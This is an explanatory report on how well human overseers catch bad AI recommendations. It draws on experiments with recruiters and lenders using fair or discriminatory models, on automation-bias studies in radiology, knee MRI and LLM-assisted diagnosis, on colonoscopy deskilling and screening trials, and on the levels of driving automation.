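European and Californian law both rely on reviewers to notice a bad recommendation and correct it. The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested whether recruiters and lenders do this when the AI discriminates. Other experiments have examined how much control people want over an algorithm and whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer to the person it affects.

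### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues wanted professionals to choose between real people rather than invented profiles, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four single-digit numbers, which represented doing a job. They also decided how much they would repay if lent 100 points that they could turn into 300, which represented repaying a loan. On average they solved 61 sums and offered to repay 108 points.

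The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men over women and, to a lesser extent, Germans over Italians. The fair models did not use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a discriminatory one. They all saw the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. Those with AI also saw its grades for each characteristic and for the applicant overall, which they could ignore. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and lenders earned more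 if the borrower repaid more.

Before choosing, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. This let the researchers estimate how closely each choice followed the AI's grades and the professional's own preferences.

The researchers also told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore tested whether people would resist a bias they knew about, which is easier than noticing one they haven't been told about.

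### Overseers followed both systems equally little

The researchers expected professionals to follow the fair AI more often than the discriminatory one, but found no difference. People gave little weight to either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in any pair, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

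They also gained nothing from the advice. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders without AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lenders with fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lenders with discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters without AI | 59.1 sums solved | – |
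| Recruiters with fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recruiters with discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance at picking applicants. Following the AI would have earned them only slightly more, about 84 cents for a recruiter with the discriminatory model. This difference may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not check them on a separate group.

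Short summaries of the experiment can give opposite impressions. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC unit behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness. Both statements are accurate, but a reader of the second might think that overseers usually followed the AI.

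Weak advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI. The team's publications give different results for the discriminatory AI. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the longer report mainly show a weaker preference for women, and a bias against women only among male professionals.

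The findings on nationality are clearer. Professionals who used the discriminatory AI chose Italians less often. The drop was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone.

### What overseers added of their own

Many professionals said they preferred applicants of a particular gender or nationality. 51% favoured men, 60% favoured Germans, and only 17% called gender irrelevant. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or for Italians chose them more often, whether they had a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

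Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man 6, and the recruiter will hire a woman only if he thinks she is at least 2 points better. With an accurate AI, he sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, he might wrongly guess 8 for her and 5 for him, and hire the woman. The researchers found no consistent sign of this effect. Professionals' preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

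Whether the human made things worse depends on what the employer would otherwise do. Adding a recruiter when the employer would have followed the fair AI automatically brings back preferences that the AI did not have. But if the recruiter would have decided alone, adding the fair AI reduces gender bias and doesn't appear to increase any other bias.

The professionals probably limited the harm from the discriminatory AI, since following it every time would have favoured men and Germans far more. But they did this by disregarding AI advice in general. They ignored the fair AI just as often, so there is little sign that they recognised unfair advice and rejected it for that reason, even though their override rate alone would have suggested vigilant oversight.

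### Confident, and mistaken about their own reliance

Professionals were fairly confident in their choices, rating their confidence at about 3.3 out of 4 on average, but their results were no better than chance. Those who said they had relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to have followed it. Despite the warning, people with the discriminatory AI rated it about as fair as others rated the fair one. An employer who surveys staff about whether they are in control of a system may therefore learn very little about what those staff actually do.

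The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. Seven, all working in Italy, also joined group discussions. Most saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its policies, even where those might be biased. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers will go along with a discriminatory AI if it serves their organisation's aims. This is plausible, but it is based on only a few interviews, because the experiment did not vary employers' aims.

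The interviewees were happy for AI to process data but less willing to let it guide a decision, and they doubted it could judge how someone came across in an interview. One described a bank where staff could depart from the AI's risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view. Others asked for clear guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

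More practice with a system may not teach people to judge it. In The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers described their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. The researchers also gave examples of success, including British child welfare specialists who corrected wrong advice.

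### What the experiment shows about real workplaces

The JRC study had several advantages over studies that give students imaginary cases. Its participants hired or lent money for a living, and more than half regularly used software to support such decisions. Their choices also affected what they and the applicants earned. The researchers could separate the AI's influence from that of the applicants' qualities by comparing groups that received different advice.

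The setting was still far from a normal office. Recruiters don't hire a store manager based on six facts and a grade, and participants questioned why a recruiter would look at income. Participants also had no supervisor, no backlog and no rejected applicants who might sue. The researchers excluded about a third of the professionals who started, for failing questions that checked whether they understood the task, but employers can't be that selective about who uses their software.

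The experiment also removed one of the main reasons to want a human, because the JRC's lenders could not talk to applicants and saw only what the AI could use. Their poor results therefore don't show that a loan officer who has met the customer would add nothing. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

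The experiment may also have encouraged people to accept discrimination, because the discriminatory AI was the more accurate one. A recruiter who cared about her earnings had a reason to use it, whereas a real employer also has to consider the law.

The "fair" AI was fair only in the sense that it did not use gender or nationality. Characteristics such as income can differ between men and women, so a model can disadvantage women even without using data on gender. Experts at a JRC workshop on the results asked whether leaving out such data guarantees fairness.

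The JRC could check decisions by counting sums and repayments, but a workplace has no agreed answer to compare them with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer in hiring has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which may not match the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have mostly judged discrimination by the context of each case. Without a known correct outcome, it is hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on the AI.

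### Screening CVs with a biased language model

People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment on hiring with language models. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to select candidates for 16 occupations from CVs of similar quality. Names and memberships of community groups indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The AI recommendations came from simulated models, which the researchers had set to favour particular racial or ethnic groups to different degrees.

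Participants selected the groups at equal rates without AI or with unbiased recommendations. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. The AI's bias could affect the choices even of participants who considered its recommendations poor or unimportant.

Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI so much more than the JRC's professionals did. The CVs were about equally good, so following a recommendation settled a difficult choice without requiring participants to pick a much worse candidate. The JRC's applicants differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had just written down which of these they valued. The JRC also warned people about the discriminatory model. The American participants were not working as recruiters with a real vacancy to fill, so the 90% figure may not apply to an HR department.

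The experiments therefore don't support a single prediction about how often overseers accept an AI's advice. They more consistently found that people did not reliably identify and reject biased recommendations. A recruiter using a real language model might find this even harder, because the model can support a biased recommendation with a fluent paragraph about the candidate's strengths.

### A small adjustment is enough

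According to notes from the JRC's workshop with experts, people want "some sort of perceived control". Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had already tested how little control people need to be satisfied, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than people, particularly after learning that it makes mistakes.

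Participants predicted the percentiles that 20 school students had achieved in a standardised maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and varied how far participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Participants who chose the model |
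|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles on every forecast | About 70% in each group |

In the second experiment, people liked being able to adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles about as much as being able to adjust it by up to 10. Even if someone always moved the forecast in the right direction, the 2-percentile limit would let them reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best. The participants wanted some influence over the result but did not seem to mind how much they had.

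In another experiment, people who could make limited adjustments were more satisfied with the process than those who could make none. They were also more likely to believe that the model was better than they were and to choose it again.

This limited control improved accuracy because it led people to use a model that was better than their own judgement. The tight limit also stopped them from spoiling its forecasts. The JRC's professionals, who could ignore the AI completely, lost most of the benefit of its advice. A company with a reliable model could therefore reasonably let its staff adjust the forecasts slightly.

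Allowing only small adjustments is dangerous when the model is bad. Suppose a lender's system scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wrongly takes 20 points from people who have recently changed jobs. Loan officers who may add or subtract 2 points can correct at most 2 of those 20. If they react as the forecasters did, they will still be happier with the system and trust it more. This is an extrapolation, because Dietvorst and his colleagues did not test a model that was worse than its users, but the preference for small adjustments doesn't depend on the model being good.

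In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test online and mostly confirmed the basic result, though they also reported difficulties in reproducing it. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose which type of algorithm to train, but not when they could choose which information it considered. Having a say over both the model and its forecasts made people no more willing to use the model than having a say over one of the two.

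### A human's name on the decision

Applicants usually can't adjust anything, and learn only the result and perhaps that a person took part. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) described the same workplace decisions to different people, attributing them to either a manager or an algorithm. Respondents thought the two were equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

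David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) offered an explanation in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*. People could regard an algorithm as unfair even if it was less biased than a manager, because they thought it reduced them to numbers and ignored qualities that need context to understand. The JRC's interviewees, who were on the hiring side, similarly doubted that AI could judge a candidate's softer qualities.

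Adding people to an automated process can restore much of its legitimacy. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about different ways of deciding the EU's budget. Respondents tended to regard a decision by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the quality of the process and its results about as highly when AI and politicians decided together as when politicians decided alone. However, they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

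These respondents were judging a description, so they couldn't know how carefully the politicians would check the AI. The mention of the politicians' involvement was enough to produce this reaction. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) count this kind of reaction among the benefits of oversight, writing that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. They give no figures for this and acknowledge that people often oversee algorithms badly.

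Greater trust can make outcomes worse when the reviewer doesn't really check the decisions. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 50 applicants, and an employee confirms every refusal within seconds. The bank can truthfully write that an employee reviewed each application. If 10 applicants decide not to complain because of that statement, they lose their best chance of a correction, and the bank loses 10 chances to find the fault.

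No experiment described here measured both halves of this example, because Lee, Newman and their colleagues studied perceptions and the JRC studied choices. Budget decisions differ from loan refusals, and someone who has just been refused a mortgage may be harder to reassure than someone answering a survey. Still, it would be unwise to treat public acceptance as evidence that a reviewer is catching errors.

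### The value of being heard

Defenders of human review can reply that it also protects dignity, even when it changes no decision. Listening to an applicant before refusing her shows that the organisation takes her seriously as a person, and lets her put her questions to someone.

Psychologists found evidence for this long before the current debate about AI. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke too late to change anything still considered the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Those who spoke beforehand considered it fairest, so the chance to influence the target mattered too.

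This is a good argument for giving the applicant a hearing, but a poor one for merely having an employee sign off on the decision. An employee who confirms a refusal in a few seconds has not listened to the applicant, so the applicant gets neither a correction nor the respect that the argument relies on. She may feel better if she believes that somebody considered her case, but that belief is false. A reviewer who reads her letter, talks to her and explains the refusal does give her something of value, even if measured outcomes don't improve.

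Whether the listener must be human is less certain. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about imaginary court cases. Respondents thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. People may therefore value human judges partly for the procedure that usually comes with them.

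Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company on an experiment with 70,000 job applicants. A human interviewed some of them, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and a third group could choose between the two. In that third group, 78% chose the AI. Applicants rated both kinds of interview similarly, and those who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers.

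But human recruiters assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment does not show that applicants would accept a process with no people in it. Some applicants may have chosen the AI because it was convenient or because they were nervous about talking to a recruiter. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

A preference survey also can't settle what an organisation owes people. Someone who would happily talk to a machine may still be entitled to an answer from a person who takes responsibility for refusing her. But a reviewer who can act on what she says can also act on their own preferences, as the JRC's professionals did. A hearing that helps one applicant may then lead to another losing the job because the reviewer liked her less.

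## Doctors diagnosing with AI

Doctors are much better placed to catch an AI's mistakes than the recruiters and lenders in the JRC's experiment. They train for years, can examine the scan themselves, and usually have full authority to reject the software's output. California law requires that authority for some insurance decisions. Surgery or a later test often reveals the right diagnosis, so researchers can check whether the doctor or the AI was wrong.

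### How researchers measure the harm from wrong advice

In most studies, researchers give doctors scans or written case histories with a known answer and compare their judgements with and without an AI's suggestion. The AI may make too few mistakes to study, so researchers often plant wrong suggestions among the right ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, so that they were wrong but still plausible.

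To tell whether AI advice helps or harms doctors' diagnoses, we need to know how accurate they are alone. Suppose they get 80% of cases right with good advice and 60% with bad advice. If they would have got 75% right alone, the bad advice lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. If they would have got 60% right alone, the bad advice did no harm and the good advice raised their accuracy by 20 points. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included this comparison in a study of patients with acute respiratory failure. HealthDay (2023) reports that ordinary AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate and systematically biased advice made them less accurate.

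### Mammograms with planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) defined automation bias as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

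| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. The study had no condition without AI, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, since it may only move an image to a neighbouring category.

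Radiologists can also make errors of omission, missing something because the software did not point it out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They were less likely to look directly at the tumour, and looked at it for less time when they did. This suggests that the AI's advice affected both where they searched and how they judged what they saw.

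Expertise protected doctors better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without a false AI report of an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), but only 23% with one. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. But each figure comes from only 30 readings, and dismissing a false alarm may be easier than noticing a tumour that the software has missed.

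### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital tested doctors with an AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check MRI scans of 200 knees for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament. They randomly assigned each clinician to start with or without the AI. After a break of at least two weeks, the clinicians switched and judged the same scans again. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis with a confidence level based on its past accuracy, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on diagnoses with low confidence.

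The team counted automation bias only when a clinician diagnosed a scan correctly without the AI but incorrectly after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. This is stricter than checking whether people favour a system's suggestions, because it requires some evidence that the clinician could have got the case right alone. The researchers found automation bias in 132 of 8,000 readings and attributed to it 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI.

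The AI misled clinicians in 132 readings, which made up almost half of the mistakes they made with AI but 1.7% of all readings. In 833 readings (10.4%), clinicians who were wrong on their own were right after the AI gave the correct diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so mistakes fell from roughly 1,020 to 290. A better AI could increase the share of mistakes caused by automation bias. If it had prevented every mistake except those 132, the share would have been 100%.

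In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on AI liability, Bauer (2026) cites the 45.5% figure as an example of how the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias fails. He doesn't mention that the same clinicians made over 70% fewer mistakes with the AI. The figure does support his narrower point that knowing about the risk does not remove it, since the researchers had warned the clinicians beforehand.

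The least specialised clinicians were misled most often, but they also gained most:

| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Mistakes corrected per person | Mistakes caused per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

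The AI was right in about 91% of the readings. In those cases, the clinicians' accuracy rose from about 88% alone to 99% with the AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 67%. So they still rejected a lot of wrong advice, and together with the AI they did better than either did alone. This is the synergy that Gaube and colleagues treat as the most demanding level of oversight.

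Some of the 132 cases may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In about 64 readings, clinicians switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong. If similar random changes went from right to wrong, the AI caused fewer than 132 mistakes.

Like the JRC's recruiters and lenders, the clinicians were poor judges of how much they had relied on the system. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One called its mistakes "obvious".

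### Language models with flawed advice

An image-reading AI usually gives a label or a score, but a language model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial testing whether doctors follow such advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions and the other suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

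The result shows that training and being free to choose whether to use the AI did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. Because the comparison group received good advice, the result doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than unaided doctors. Some of the difference may be due to good advice helping the comparison group.

A later trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce doctors' automation bias, which the paper defines as the uncritical acceptance of automated output. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated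 its advice on each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

The traffic light may work less well in practice. Researchers had inserted the errors, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. If several models have learned the same error about a rare disease, they may all give a wrong recommendation a green light.

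### Does AI make doctors less skilled?

An AI can also weaken a doctor's judgement over time, which a single test of its advice will not reveal. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. Adenomas are growths that can develop into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one.

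A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after endoscopists began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would mean 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. A plausible explanation is that the endoscopists had come to expect the software to direct their attention and searched less thoroughly without it.

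However, the study was observational, and endoscopists were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Other things may have changed over the same period. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have them, leaving lower-risk patients for examinations without it. Heavier workloads could also have lowered detection. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also advises caution.

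A larger study in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

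| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found polyps more often while they had the AI. When they worked without it again, their results were about the same as before, after adjustment for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the software. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in any phase.

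The Norwegian study is good evidence that using AI for a while does not always reduce skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The study also lacked a comparison group that never used AI, so other changes over time could have hidden a decline or a gain.

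Neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Even the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. A doctor who has used AI from the first day of training may never acquire the skill that these doctors kept.

### Screening trials: more cancers found with less work

The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, which Sánchez also reviews. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the programme, but in the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and a single radiologist read most of them. The final analysis of detection covered 105,934 women.

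| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screening rounds include tumours that radiologists missed. Their rate was no worse with AI, within the margin that the researchers had set, so the programme did not save work by missing more tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The benefit to patients could be smaller than the number of extra detections if some of those cancers were harmless.

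Randomised trials of colonoscopy also found improvements. AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists suggest that the gain may not appear in every clinic.

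### Why both sets of results can be true

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when the AI is wrong, whereas screening trials measure the overall result, including the many cases in which the AI is right. AI can therefore improve a screening programme even if doctors rarely correct its mistakes.

Whether an AI helps radiologists find more cancers depends on how many it misses. Suppose radiologists working alone find 71 of 100 cancers. With an AI, they find 85% of the cancers it flags but only 39% of those it misses. The 71% and 39% come from the eye-tracking study, and the 85% is an assumption. If the AI misses 10 of the 100 cancers, the radiologists find about 80 in total, nine more than they would alone. If it misses 40, they find only about 67. Once it misses more than about 30, they find fewer cancers with the AI than without it.

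Some experiments plant errors more often than a good system would make them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, while the knee AI was wrong about 9% of the time. A high error rate helps researchers study how doctors respond to mistakes, but using it to estimate total harm would exaggerate the danger of a more accurate system. But an AI may perform worse in a hospital with different patients or scanners. Sánchez cites a widely used system for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

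The benefit also depends on the doctor's skill. The knee experts made few mistakes for the AI to correct, so the mistakes it caused offset more of its benefit. It corrected about three of an expert's mistakes for each one it caused, compared with eight for the other orthopaedic doctors. A hospital could reasonably give AI advice to its general staff and withhold it from its specialists, or show it to the specialists only after they had recorded a diagnosis.

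Laboratory conditions may distort results in either direction. In the knee study, clinicians checked 200 scans for a single injury without examining a patient, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They might be more careful in a clinic. But a radiologist who screens women for cancer sees fewer than ten cases in 1,000, and may pay less attention than someone who knows researchers are testing them.

Better overall results can still leave some patients worse off. In the example where the AI misses 10 cancers, radiologists working alone would have found about seven of them, but with the AI they find only four. About three women therefore lose an early diagnosis, while about 12 others gain one. This net gain is a strong case for using the AI, but the three women might still object that a doctor overlooked a tumour because the software had indicated no cause for concern.

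### Who reads first

If a doctor sees the AI's answer first, it may anchor their judgement. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. One remedy is to have doctors record an opinion before they see the AI's answer.

But AI does not always make doctors less accurate. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the model then compared the two opinions and criticised each possible diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, but the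 group that saw the model's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This is consistent with the finding on deference, because the model scored close to 90% by itself and a physician who deferred to it would usually do better. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects patients best when the AI is wrong. When physicians answered first, the AI's advice raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

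Everett and colleagues also found a problem with letting the doctor go first. The AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The model could see the doctor's diagnoses and seems to have been influenced by them. A doctor may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects their own opinion. To get an independent second opinion, a hospital would have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

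The design of the exchange may matter more than its order. Goh, Gallo and colleagues had earlier given physicians the ordinary chatbot for the same kind of cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). According to Sánchez, physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues credit the larger gain in their own trial to the structured comparison of opinions. Their explanation is plausible, but the two trials involved different physicians, and neither randomly assigned them to the ordinary chatbot or the structured version.

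Another option is to show the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. The Beijing researchers used the clinicians' earlier answers to calculate what would have happened if they had hidden the advice for the 16 scans on which the AI was least reliable. The AI would have misled clinicians in 77 readings instead of 132, and would still have corrected them in 806 instead of 833. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265. The researchers did not test this in a new round. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a simulation study, found that hiding advice helps most when the human is better than the AI, and that showing all of it works best when the AI is better.

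### Deciding, checking or signing

These arrangements give doctors different roles. A physician who examines the patient and forms a diagnosis before consulting the AI still makes the decision. A radiologist who starts from the AI's rating and looks for reasons to reject it is checking the AI's work. A doctor who confirms the rating without examining the image is only rubber-stamping it. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a paper on medical responsibility, warns that automation bias can turn a clinician into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output.

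A signed report may look the same in all three cases. Reading time is an unreliable clue. In the knee study, the orthopaedic doctors without sports medicine training took 16.1 seconds per scan on their own and 8.9 with the AI, about as long as the experts needed. They might have been signing the AI's diagnosis, or the AI might have helped them find the right part of the scan faster. Their accuracy rose sharply, but signing a good AI's diagnoses would also produce accurate reports. The best evidence is what they did when the AI was wrong.

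When two radiologists read each screening scan, the second can catch what the first missed. If software replaces the second radiologist and the first sees its result before reading, the two opinions are no longer independent. The remaining radiologist has to make the decision and check the software, with no colleague to check either. MASAI shows that this can work well with a good system. But if the software later started to miss a certain kind of tumour, fewer people would be likely to notice.

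Software can sometimes diagnose disease without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist reviewing its results at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About one in eight people with the disease would therefore be wrongly cleared, and a specialist who signed every result without looking would not catch these errors.

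## Automated driving: from supervising driver to user-in-charge

Someone supervising an automated car may have only two or three seconds to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually look at the scan again. Traffic law has traditionally given the task of supervising the car to the person behind the wheel. Britain has now passed a law under which the person in the driving seat of some cars will not have to watch the road, and a company will be responsible for how the car drives.

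### Who has to watch the road

The engineering organisation SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The person must watch the road throughout because the system may miss a hazard and give no warning. Despite its name, Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

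At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as on a motorway in good weather. The person may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to be ready to take over while it stays within its limits. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person can.

People at Levels 2 and 3 are both on the loop, since the car keeps driving unless they step in. A Level 2 driver has to spot the system's mistakes, while a Level 3 user only has to respond to a request to take over. Gaube and colleagues treat that kind of handover as the least demanding form of oversight, but it can still be hard at speed. A stop function like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't solve the problem, because a car that halts in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

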